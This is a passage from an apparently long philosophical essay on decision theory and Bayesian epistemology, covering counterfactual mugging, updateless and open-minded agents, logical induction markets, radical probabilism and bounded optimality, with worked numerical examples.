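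An agent that conditionalizes on the toss keeps its money, since paying would cost $100 and bring nothing in return. But before the toss, counting each dollar as one unit of utility, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950,

and the policy of refusing was worth 0. An updateless agent pays. It knows that the coin landed tails, but it follows the policy that is best by its prior, and that policy prescribes paying on tails. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, or UDT, is the best-known theory of this kind.

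In most problems, updateless agents and conditionalizing agents act the same way. The coin-watcher's best policy by its prior was to take the bet after three heads, and it would make the same choice by updating. The two methods agree because its choice after three heads affects only what happens after three heads. They disagree in Nesov's case because the choice on tails also determines the prize on heads.

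The main argument for paying is that anyone who knew about the deal in advance would want to be bound to it. Nesov suggests a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused Omega, though an updateless agent would pay without one. Philosophers also discuss "sophisticated" planners, who adopt only plans they expect to carry out and so never break one. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Dai points out that such a planner, given the chance before the toss, would turn itself into an agent that pays. The argument against paying is that the coin has already landed and nobody anywhere will receive the $10,000.

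The case for paying also depends on the prior. If the prior probability of heads is h, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only if h is greater than 1/101. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. The coin has already landed by the time you hear of it, so you have to work out what probability you would have given heads before you knew the result.

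Whether to pay Omega also depends on what else you think might have happened. A commenter on Nesov's essay imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − q) and refusing is worth 10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. Another commenter replies that No-mega is irrelevant once you have met Omega. An agent that updates can give that reply, but an updateless agent still assigns No-mega its original probability.

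### An agent that never outgrows its prior

If an agent conditionalizes, seeing enough heads in a row can make up for a poor prior about a coin. An updateless agent may learn just as much about which world it is in, but it still gives the worlds it has ruled out their original weight when it chooses a policy.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* shows what this can lead to. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for every week in which you would have given up the $100. An updateless agent keeps paying forever because its calculation never changes. After a hundred weeks, it has spent $10,000 on a possibility it has known to be false since the first visit. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by then.

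His other example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. Suppose an agent's prior assigns a probability of 0.5 to ending up there and 0.5 to ending up on Earth, where it will meet Omega. Under this prior, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $2,475 (0.5 × $4,950). If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent will refuse to pay Omega, even after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard.

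A commenter objects that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since one who starts out confident that a god will reward people after death for avoiding apples may never eat an apple. Demski answers that the updateless agent is worse off. An ordinary Bayesian will eat apples if evidence lowers its probability for the god enough. Evidence can also convince the updateless agent that it isn't in Lizard World, but this doesn't change its policy, because its calculation uses only the prior probability of Lizard World. This seems right, although it doesn't show that the agent is making a mistake by its own standards. If 0.5 was a reasonable prior probability for Lizard World, refusing Omega was a reasonable policy.

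### Acting forever on an early mistake

Cole Wyeth takes the objection further in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. An updateless agent is supposed to keep every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, but updateless theorists disagree about how early. On the strongest view, the time is before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reason. Dai's version also keeps the agent's early beliefs about mathematics fixed. Suppose Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, and the agent hasn't yet calculated the digit. If it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each answer, it may keep paying for the sake of the wrong one even after it has done the calculation. Wyeth complains that an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics, and he says he wouldn't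 build a robot that way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the usual reply in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He says that updateless agents do learn, in the sense that they react to new information in the way their past selves would have wanted, so their policies can depend on anything they find out later.

A small example supports him. Suppose Omega never mentioned that its coin was fair, and the agent starts out 99% sure that all of Omega's coins have two tails. It gives the remaining 1% to their being fair, so its prior for heads is 0.005. Before making its offer, Omega tosses another of its coins in front of the agent.

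| Policy | Value by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 |
| Always pay | −49.50 |
| Pay only if the earlier coin landed heads | 24.75 |

The third policy is best. A head proves that the coins are fair, so an agent following this policy pays only where its prior was wrong. The policy's value is the 0.01 chance of fair coins, times the 0.5 chance of an earlier head, times 4,950. The agent corrects its mistake about the coins without ever changing its prior.

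The reply works whenever the prior favours letting a later fact make a difference, but not in Lizard World, where the prior favours ignoring the evidence. The essayist Yudkowsky was answering accepts that updateless agents can learn, but adds that there is no rule, independent of an agent's beliefs, for deciding which information its actions should depend on. That choice depends on the prior, so a bad prior may lead to a bad choice. The reply also doesn't help with possibilities that the prior leaves out. A participant in the discussion of *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* says that "eventually your prior needs to end", and he thinks it ends well before anyone knows enough to commit to something forever.

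Wyeth considers several solutions. One is to construct a prior that makes nearly every commitment look bad until the agent is well informed. Another is for the agent to make commitments using everything it knows now, instead of asking what it would have committed to long ago. He admits that an agent free to do this from the start might make commitments while it still knew almost nothing.

Demski explores a compromise he calls eventual learning. The agent acts updatelessly, but from a prior already updated on observations older than some cut-off, which keeps moving forward. With a delay of one year, it would pay Omega 52 times for the same toss and then stop. Before the toss, though, it would expect to do better by paying forever, so it has a reason to remove the cut-off from its own design. Demski uses eventual learning to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't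 insist that rationality requires it.

Demski also sketches a version in which the possible worlds bargain. Suppose you have $500, Omega will come to you five times about the same toss, and you maximize the product of your final wealth on heads and your final wealth on tails. Paying twice leaves $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying five times gives zero, because you end with nothing on tails. So you would pay twice and then refuse, which fits the intuition that some payments are worth making but an endless series isn't. But Demski grants that he would need to explain why the tails world would bargain at all, since it only loses in a single mugging.

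### Replacing the prior behind a plan

All of these proposals concern possibilities the agent had in mind from the start. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of new possibilities. They distinguish open-minded agents from closed-minded ones, which ignore the discovery and keep to their plan. This makes closed-minded agents dynamically consistent but may leave them without guidance. For example, someone who learns in the middle of a board game that the rules forbid their planned move has no plan for what to do instead.

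An open-minded agent first adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at the outset, over all the possibilities it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. The theory does not specify how to choose the new prior, and any of the rules for awareness growth could supply one.

An open-minded agent is still updateless. Suppose you took it for granted that Omega's coin was fair, and after it lands tails you realize that it might have had two tails. If you think you should have given that possibility a probability of 0.4, your revised prior for heads is 0.3. Paying is worth 0.3 × 10,000 − 0.7 × 100 = 2,930 by this prior, so you pay, although you know you will get nothing for it. If you think you should have been 99% sure of two tails, your revised prior for heads is 0.005, and you refuse. You then refuse because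 the plan to pay was bad from the beginning, whereas someone who conditionalizes refuses because the coin landed tails.

### Chicken against a perfect predictor

Macé and his co-authors analyze a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Alice's opponent moves first, but it predicts her whole policy perfectly and picks its best response. For Alice, winning is worth 1, yielding to an opponent who keeps going is worth −1, and a crash is worth −10. If her policy is to yield when the opponent keeps going, it keeps going and she gets −1, whereas if her policy is never to yield, it swerves and she gets 1. As far as she knows at the start, never yielding is clearly best.

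Now suppose there is another kind of opponent, who keeps going whatever Alice does. If the prior probability of meeting this opponent is p, the two policies are worth

never yield: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p

yield: −1.

Never yielding is better if p is less than 2/11, or about 0.18. (*Open-minded updatelessness* scores a win as 0, which makes the threshold 1/10.)

Alice starts out unaware that some opponents always keep going, so she commits to never yielding. Then she sees her opponent keep going, which she had thought impossible, and realizes that such opponents exist. If she is closed-minded, she drives on anyway, but if she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given this kind of opponent at the start.

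If her answer is 0.1, she also drives on, because under her revised prior never yielding is worth −0.1 and yielding is worth −1. She can work out that she will crash, since a perfect predictor would have foreseen that she wouldn't yield and would have swerved, so her opponent must be the one who never swerves. She accepts a certain crash because, at the start, there was a 90% chance that she would face a predictor who would give way. Open-mindedness therefore doesn't protect an updateless agent from knowingly doing itself great harm.

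If her answer is 0.3, she yields.

| Alice's policy | Against the predictor (0.7) | Against the opponent who always keeps going (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yield | 1 | −10 | −2.3 |
| Yield once she is aware of the second opponent | −1 | −1 | −1 |

### Exploiting an open mind

Yielding at 0.3 leaves Alice worse off against the predictor. The predictor foresees that if it keeps going, she will think of the stubborn opponent, revise her prior and swerve, so it keeps going. Had she been closed-minded, it would have swerved and she would have won. The predictor gains by making her aware of something true and relevant. Macé and his co-authors call an agent exploitable if an opponent can profit in this way by increasing the agent's awareness.

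They use the example in the table to show that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior. To be unexploitable, Alice must keep going after she becomes aware, because the predictor will exploit any policy that has her yield at that point. But by her revised prior, that policy is worse than yielding by 1.3 in expectation. It gains 2 against the predictor, with probability 0.7, and loses 9 against the stubborn opponent, with probability 0.3. If her revised prior for the stubborn opponent is below 2/11, there is no conflict, because the unexploitable policy is also the best one.

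When Alice must choose, Macé and his co-authors favour the choice that is optimal under her revised prior. She now thinks she should have started with a probability of 0.3, and at that probability avoiding crashes is worth some exploitation.

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, the writer who first described commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before their rivals do, doubts that open-mindedness solves the problem. An agent could deliberately behave in a way its rivals had never imagined. They would revise their priors to include that behaviour, conclude that they should have planned to give in to it, and give in. Agents would then race to be the first to shape what the others thought was possible. The reply is that an agent fully aware from the start would also have wanted to give in, so open-mindedness leaves an agent no worse off than full awareness would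 have.

This is a good reply as long as Alice can set her revised prior without being influenced by what she has just seen. It is supposed to be the prior she should have had before her opponent moved, but she is choosing it while a car comes toward her. If she would have calmly chosen 0.1 and the sight of the car makes her choose 0.3, the observation has influenced her prior, and the predictor benefits from the error. The predictor would have swerved if it had foreseen 0.1. An agent with firm principles for setting priors is therefore harder to exploit than one that reacts to whatever possibility its opponent brings to mind.

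She could also have prepared for surprises with a catch-all hypothesis. Macé and his co-authors agree that this might have kept her from committing too early. But she would still have to decide what to do once she could describe the stubborn opponent and give it its own probability.

### Whose commitment it is

When an open-minded Alice yields, she appears to break an earlier commitment. She made that commitment to herself, and only because it was best by a prior she has since rejected. A debt or a promise to someone else would still bind her after she changed her prior, as it would bind anyone.

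A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* suggests that agents never really commit their future selves to anything. Instead, they do what they would have committed themselves to, given a prior that they reconstruct now. On this view, nobody ever made the commitment that guides Alice after her discovery. Her earlier self never had a prior that included the stubborn opponent, so it could not have used one to choose a policy. The open-minded Alice defers to a better-informed version of her earlier self, which she has to construct from her present views.

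That makes the commitment hers, but it raises the worry that she could excuse herself from any plan by "discovering" a convenient prior. After the coin lands tails, it would suit her to decide that her prior for heads should have been below 1/101. Omega would have predicted this, and she would have received nothing if the coin had landed heads. An agent gains from her commitments only if she would revise her prior in the same way whether or not the revision suited her.

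The predictor responds to how Alice would actually behave in every situation, including one in which she has thought of an opponent that she can't yet describe. If she is disposed to yield on becoming aware of that opponent, then she was never an agent who wouldn't yield, whatever she told herself at the start. Her real policy already included her way of revising her prior, and the plan she had in mind was an incomplete description of that policy. In that sense the commitment belongs to the continuing system with those dispositions, and it can outlast the prior that seemed to justify it.

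Demski reaches a similar position from the other direction. He imagines people building a machine to act updatelessly on the human prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates. Suppose acting on an even mixture of the two would be disastrous according to the correct one. The builders would surely want the machine to find out which prior was correct and drop the other, rather than stay committed to the mixture. Demski thinks people are in the same position themselves, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. He concludes that some condition must separate what an agent should update on from what it shouldn't, though he doesn't claim to have found it. A commenter objects that no one can tell in general which updates are safe, since another agent might punish this update too.

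An open-minded agent might also choose to close its mind. Macé and his co-authors give three possible reasons: following a fixed plan takes less computation, the agent may fear that further reflection will give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or other agents may find a fixed plan easier to predict and so respond to it better. Nesov would give the second reason for resisting value drift, and it depends on how much more the agent trusts its present judgment than its later judgment.

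Whether an updateless agent would keep its decision theory if it could rewrite it is partly a mathematical question. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that it would. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, each under particular conditions. Demski argues that a broad prior contains so many strange possibilities that an agent starting with one might well rewrite itself out of ignorance.

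## Beliefs that change through computation alone

When Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, the agent assigns a probability to something it could calculate. This causes trouble even for a reasoner that has made no commitments. Suppose such a reasoner assigns a probability of 1/10 to the millionth decimal digit of π being a 7. It then runs a program that shows the digit is a 1, and its probability for a 7 drops to zero even though it has observed nothing outside itself.

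The reasoner's original probability was incoherent. In the standard model, every state is a way things could be, and this digit is a 1 in all of them. The event "the digit is a 1" must therefore have probability 1, and "the digit is a 7" must have probability 0 because it contains no states. A reasoner with a coherent prior would have been certain of the digit from the start. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience because it applies to every truth of logic and mathematics.

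*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives the same problem from a single rule of probability: if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of each mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The paper distinguishes this logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty about the world. Someone who knows which program a computer is running may be unsure of its output because they didn't see the input or because they haven't worked through the program, and thinking can help only in the second case.

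Changes of belief that come from calculation are harder for a defender of fixed priors to explain than the other changes. The coin-watcher that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 moves between two coherent priors, and the doctor's old probabilities were coherent over the causes she had thought of. The reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit has no coherent prior to keep. If every state must be logically possible, a modeller can't fix this by adding states to the prior. Treating the program's output as evidence doesn't help either, because a coherent reasoner already knows what a working computer would print. When it sees "1" on the screen, it learns only that the computer works.

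These changes are also very common. If every calculation produced a new prior, and every new prior produced a new agent, then adding up a restaurant bill would turn a person into a different agent. Nesov could reply that the reasoner's real prior is an ideal one that assigns zero probability to a 7, and that the 1/10 only approximated it. But a reasoner that has to decide what to bet before doing the calculation can't use this ideal prior.

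I. J. Good recognized the problem by 1950. One proposed remedy, which Hacking discussed in 1967, is to require that B be at least as probable as A only once someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof.

### The result of a calculation as evidence

A defender of fixed priors can try to let the reasoner be uncertain about logic, just as it is uncertain about coins. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, thinks that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

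Garber was trying to explain how old evidence can support a new theory, as the five positive strips did for the food inspector. In 1915, Einstein argued that his theory of gravity explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Let h be the theory and e the peculiarity. Einstein was already certain of e, so he couldn't raise P(h) by conditioning on e. The philosopher Clark Glymour used cases like this to argue against Bayesian accounts of evidence. Garber answered that Einstein became more confident in h because he discovered that h implies e. A logically omniscient person would have known this as soon as they thought of the theory.

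Garber considers two ways to model the discovery. One is to set P(e | h) to 1 and then adjust the other probabilities to restore coherence. But there are many ways to do this, and they can raise P(h), lower it or leave it unchanged. And if the person is already certain of e, P(e | h) is already 1, so nothing changes.

Garber prefers to condition on the discovery that h implies e. He adds "h implies e" to the language as an atomic sentence, meaning one whose internal structure the model ignores. The states are now all the combinations of true and false for the atomic sentences, including those that logic rules out. The reasoner has to be certain only of sentences that are true in every combination, such as "h or not h". Garber adds the rule that if h is true and h implies e, then e is true.

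In his numerical example, the person is certain of e and has these probabilities:

| | h implies e | h does not imply e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the person learns that h implies e, they raise the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. The same method works for the digits of π. The reasoner treats "the millionth digit is a 7" as an atomic sentence with a probability of 1/10, then conditions on the result of its calculation, and its prior stays the same.

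However, the prior is coherent only over these coarser states. Someone who has calculated that the digit isn't a 7 can sell the reasoner a ticket on a 7 for 0.1 and be certain to keep the money. This isn't a Dutch book by Garber's definition, because the digit is a 7 in one of the reasoner's states. The reasoner's beliefs about logic also don't have to be consistent with each other. It can be certain that A implies B and that B implies C but doubt that A implies C, because these are three separate atomic sentences and Garber's rule doesn't connect them.

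Bayesian theory also doesn't determine whether discovering an implication should raise or lower someone's confidence in a scientific theory. If the top left cell of the table were 0.1 and the other three were 0.3, the scientific theory and the implication would each still have a probability of 0.4, but discovering the implication would lower the scientific theory's probability to 0.25. Garber proves that some priors make the discovery raise the probability instead. He grants that only a study of the historical cases could show whether scientists had such priors. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's can't solve the problem of old evidence at all, and that the classical theory allows a straightforward solution.

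Garber also gives up a single prior for everything. He compares his Bayesian model to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences and probabilities that matter for one problem. The prior stays fixed while she works on a problem, but no larger prior covers both that problem and the next. Under Garber's theory, she could therefore reverse her opinions between problems without changing a prior. This is a sensible way to analyze a particular inference, but it doesn't give the reasoner the complete starting prior that the standard model assumes.

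### A market in mathematical claims

Garber's reasoner can give an implication almost any probability until it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues want the probabilities to be good before then. They imagine a reasoner that runs a market in mathematical sentences. Each day it posts a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability.

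Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. A trader is a strategy that looks at the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

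"Logical Induction" judges whether a trader is beating the market by valuing the trader's holdings every day under each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the published theorems. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how low these values ever go but no limit to how high. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

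Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and it gains $0.50 a day from then on. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't leave that price at $0.50 forever. But a trader with the millionth digit of π built in can profit from selling "the millionth digit is 7" at $0.10 only until a proof that it isn't 7 comes out and the price falls. Its gains are limited, so the criterion allows that price for a while.

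Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process there is an algorithm that meets the criterion. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, including more of them each day, and sets prices that leave this trader with almost nothing to gain. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy a share at one price and sell it at another, it does neither at some price in between.

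The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges. Otherwise the price would keep falling below one level and rising above a higher one, and a trader could buy low and sell high without end. The limiting prices obey the rules of probability and give every theorem a price of $1. Prices also become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a program's output is always 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes far longer than the last and there is no general proof that the pattern holds. For large enough n, the market is nearly certain by day n that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2, even if the run would not finish until long after day n.

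If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the market also comes to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10%. A probability of 1/10 is incoherent in the standard model, but here good reasoning leads to it before the digit is calculated. But the result concerns large n, so it doesn't guarantee a sensible price for the millionth digit on any particular day.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. If it assumes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 0.95, its present probability for that sentence, conditional on that assumption, is at least about 0.95. In the long run, its probability for a sentence also approaches the probability it expects, on average, to give that sentence later. This closely resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, but the counterexamples of the drug and the forgotten breakfast don't apply, because the later beliefs come from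 more deduction and thought.

The inductor trusts its later self except where doing so would lead to a contradiction. For example, a sentence might be true only if the inductor will give it a probability below 0.5 tomorrow. If tomorrow's probability will be 0.5 or more, the sentence must be false, so the inductor gives it a probability near zero on that assumption.

Logical induction is still a standard reference on the subject. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to a problem about programs that cooperate only if they can prove something about each other. Such a program either finds the proof within its time limit or doesn't, so it has no intermediate degree of confidence to act on. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or after what may be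 a very long time.

### Why no day's beliefs are the prior

A logical inductor's day-1 prices are the obvious candidate for its prior, but there is generally nothing we can condition them on to get its later prices. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day. Suppose ten do on day 1 and a thousand do on day 100. If a sentence S has a positive price on day 1, conditioning on S can give positive probability to at most ten sentences, because for each such sentence A, "A and S" must be among the original ten. So conditioning the day-1 prices on any such S can't produce the day-100 prices.

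Early prices may be too inconsistent to condition on. In one example, the market's prices on day 17 don't yet follow the rules for "and", so a conjunction is priced at 0.12 and one of its parts at only 0.01. The conditional probability would then be 0.12 ÷ 0.01 = 12, so "Logical Induction" caps it at 1.

The criterion also doesn't tie later prices to those of day 1, or of any other particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days, in any way. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market could return to sensible prices on day 24. A reasoner that conditionalizes could never recover from such a change.

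The limiting prices form a coherent probability assignment, but treating them as the prior wouldn't explain how a reasoner gets from 1/10 to zero. The reasoner doesn't have these prices on any day. They describe where the reasoning would end, and they already give the correct digit of π a probability of 1.

A defender of fixed priors might answer that the algorithm amounts to a prior, because it never changes and, together with the order in which theorems appear, it determines every future price. Both reasons are true, but a prior in the standard sense is a single probability assignment, and the algorithm is a procedure for producing new assignments, most of them incoherent. One can still condition every day's prices on a new axiom, and the result is a logical inductor for the old axioms together with the new one. But this changes the whole sequence of prices, and the prices still move from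 day to day through calculation.

### Change without conditioning

If good reasoners can change their beliefs in this way, perhaps it was a mistake to require conditioning. *Radical Probabilism*, an introductory page on the discussion site LessWrong, describes radical probabilism as a form of Bayesianism, invented by Richard Jeffrey, that rejects the strong connection between conditional probabilities and updates. Demski defended the view in a 2020 essay, also titled *Radical Probabilism*, using logical induction as one of his models.

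A radical probabilist can accept the change from 1/10 to zero without looking for a proposition that the reasoner conditioned on. The same is true when thinking is less conclusive, such as when a mathematician thinks about a conjecture for an afternoon and her probability for it rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Her odds have quadrupled, as they would have if she had received evidence four times as probable given the conjecture as given its negation, so the change can be described as "virtual evidence". She may be unable to say what the evidence was, but a radical probabilist doesn't require her to.

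A whim could also move her from 0.5 to 0.8. Logical induction suggests a test, though it applies only to patterns of change. Suppose her probability for every new conjecture is 0.5 in the morning and 0.8 in the evening. A trader could buy a share each morning and sell it each evening, making 0.3 a day with no limit. To avoid this, she would have to set her morning probability closer to the one she expects to have in the evening. The test can't detect a single whim, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from it. Radical probabilism therefore doesn't meet Levi's demand for a justification of that particular change.

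The test also depends on which traders are allowed. If any computable trader is allowed, a reasoner with limited resources will lose to a trader that can work out in advance how the reasoner's beliefs will change. Logical induction avoids this by allowing only efficient traders and giving the market much more time to compute its prices. A real reasoner may face opponents who can calculate more than it can, and it can lose to them even if weaker opponents can't exploit its beliefs.

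*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) turns this idea into a measure for language models. It treats a model's probabilities for a finite set of sentences as prices and lets a trader buy or sell at most one share in total. The model's incoherence is the largest profit a trader can guarantee in every world allowed by a given set of logical relations. For example, if a model assigns probability 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, a trader can sell half a share in each. The trader receives 0.6 and pays out 0.5 whichever is true, so the incoherence is at least 0.1. Other versions of the measure allow only limited classes of traders.

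By this measure, a model that gave 1/10 to each possible value of the millionth digit would have zero incoherence, as long as the given relations didn't determine the digit. A coherent model here must also give the same probability however someone words the question. The measure applies to a model's beliefs at one time, so a model could have zero incoherence every day even if its probabilities changed from one day to the next for no reason.

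### Whether a calculation is worth its cost

A reasoner also has to decide which calculations to do. Good's theorem applies only when getting evidence takes no time or energy, but calculations take both. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues doesn't select which questions to work on.

Suppose someone offers the reasoner a bet that wins 20 units of utility if the millionth digit of π is a 7 and loses 4 if it isn't. Accepting without calculating is worth

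0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6,

so it would be better to refuse and get 0. If the reasoner can calculate the digit at a cost of c, it can accept only if the digit is a 7. That plan is worth

0.1 × 20 − c = 2 − c,

so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than 2.

A logically omniscient reasoner would pay nothing for this calculation, because it already knows that it should refuse the bet. The digit is 1, so a reasoner that pays 1.5 to calculate it will then refuse the bet and end up 1.5 worse off than if it had refused immediately. Paying was still reasonable given what the reasoner knew, but only because of an incoherent probability of 1/10. This is a good reason not to dismiss such probabilities as mere errors.

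However, working out that the calculation is worth 2 − c is itself a calculation. If c is 1, calculating the digit has a net value of 1. If working that out uses up 0.5, and deciding whether to work it out uses up another 0.5, no benefit is left. The reasoner could avoid this by first deciding how much to deliberate, but that decision would use up some of the benefit too.

The economist Barton Lipman (1991) addresses this regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. He notes that it seems inconsistent to model people with limited rationality by assuming that they choose the best decision procedure. Assuming that they choose the best procedure for choosing a procedure, and so on, doesn't remove the problem. Lipman continues the regress transfinitely, or past every finite level. He argues that the result, properly interpreted, is a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including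 every way it could refine its own perceptions. In that model, the agent must choose the option it perceives as best.

This shows that an economist can consistently describe a limited reasoner as choosing what seems best to it. It doesn't give the reasoner a method, since nobody can deliberate through infinitely many levels, and an option that seems best may be a poor one.

Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Rafael Pass instead make the cost part of the decision problem. In their models, the decision maker chooses among Turing machines, and its utility depends on both the chosen machine's output and the complexity of its computation, such as how long it runs. Suppose the reasoner will receive many bets like the one above, about different digits of π. Half are about early digits, which cost 0.01 to calculate, and half are about very late digits, which cost 10. Checking which kind of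 digit a bet is about costs 0.05. A tenth of the digits of each kind are 7s.

| Machine | Expected utility per bet |
|---|---|
| Refuse every bet | 0 |
| Accept every bet | −1.6 |
| Calculate every digit, then decide | −3.005 |
| Check first, calculate only early digits, refuse the other bets | 0.945 |

The last machine is the best of the four. A machine that knew every digit without computing it would do better still, getting 2 per bet. The standard model treats that machine's policy as available, but no real machine can carry it out. If the reasoner has to compare the machines itself, the comparison also takes computation, which the table leaves out.

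### Judging the program

The regress stops if the agent doesn't have to make the comparison. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) define an agent as bounded-optimal if, roughly, its program does at least as well in the task environment as any other program that its architecture, the machine it runs on, can run. The program doesn't have to prove that it is the best, or even represent the alternatives. In the example, the program that checks first is better than the other three whether or not it ever calculates an expected utility.

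This gives a simple account of a belief that changes through calculation. The program checks that a bet is about an early digit, assigns a probability of 1/10 to the digit being 7, calculates the digit and becomes certain. The same program is running at every step, so the agent hasn't changed, whether or not the program reached its new belief by conditioning. A program that conditions may get better results than one that doesn't, and its rating would be higher for that reason.

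Two programs can implement the same policy using very different amounts of computation, and a given machine cannot carry out most policies in time. Evaluating programs rather than policies therefore accounts for the limits that the standard model leaves out.

Bounded optimality still requires a prior. To calculate the expected utilities in the table, someone had to assume that half the bets are about early digits. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that bounded optimality depends on an expected set of problems and that it isn't obvious how to choose this set. The choice can change which program is best. If the only bet the agent will face is about the millionth digit, the best program refuses at once, because the digit is a 1 and any calculation would be wasted. The program that calculates is better only if the problems include many digits, some of which are 7s. The prior now belongs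 to the person judging the program, who can change it without changing the agent.

Das also notes that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent is usually impossible, because the design problem is itself intractable. A designer therefore has to decide how long to keep looking for a better program, and so faces the same regress that the agent avoids.

Treating an agent as the same whenever it follows its original program also permits very large changes. Suppose the program includes an instruction to accept and run any replacement program that an engineer sends. The engineer could replace all the agent's beliefs and aims overnight, and the agent would still have followed its original program exactly. Most people would treat this differently from a calculation about π, even though the same program allows both. They would want to know whether the change came from the agent's own reasoning or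 from the engineer, and they can't learn this from the fact that the program allowed it.

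## When a physical system has a prior

An engineer can replace an agent's prior only if the agent already has one. A modeller specifies the prior of a theoretical reasoner, but nobody does this for a brain. Even a machine that stores the number 0.1 has a prior of 0.1 that a coin is two-headed only if it uses that number in the right way. So anyone who says that a physical system changed its prior assumes that something about the system determined which prior it had.

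### Two designs for a Bayesian reasoner

In *Three or four ways to implement Bayesianism* (2024), Alexander Pruss describes two ways to build a reasoner that conditionalizes. An overwriter keeps one book of current credences and rewrites it after every observation. A record-keeper keeps its original prior in one book and its observations in another, and calculates a credence only when someone asks for it. The record-keeper needs more and more memory and repeats many calculations, so Pruss thinks an overwriter would be more efficient as software.

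The two designs give the same answers as long as the prior stays the same. Suppose that after three heads, each coin-watcher replaces its prior of 0.1 with 0.5. The record-keeper changes one number, and its next answer is 8/9 instead of 8/17. The overwriter no longer has the 0.1, so it must first work backward from its current credences.

Conditionalization erases the prior probabilities of everything the evidence rules out, so the prior sometimes can't be recovered. Suppose two reasoners that overwrite their old probabilities when they update also consider the possibility that a coin is two-tailed, which one thinks unlikely and the other thinks likely.

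| | Two-tailed coin unlikely | Two-tailed coin likely |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for a fair coin | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prior for a two-headed coin | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Prior for a two-tailed coin | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Two-headed coin after three heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-headed coin after revising the prior | 0.8 | 0.4 |

After three heads, their books are identical. Each now decides that it should have given trick coins a total probability of 0.5, divided between the two kinds in the same ratio as before. The revision should take one of them to 0.8 and the other to 0.4, but neither can tell which number applies to it, because its book no longer shows the original ratio.

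Pruss also describes a compromise in which the reasoner stores its original prior alongside its current credences. Ordinary updates change only the credences. When the reasoner revises its prior, it conditions the new one on everything it is now certain of. This works if, as Pruss assumes, a prior never gives a contingent claim a probability of 0 or 1, because any certainty about such a claim must then come from observation. He thinks people are most like overwriters, which makes it hard for them to revise a prior responsibly, and he suggests that they keep a diary.

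### Assigning beliefs to states

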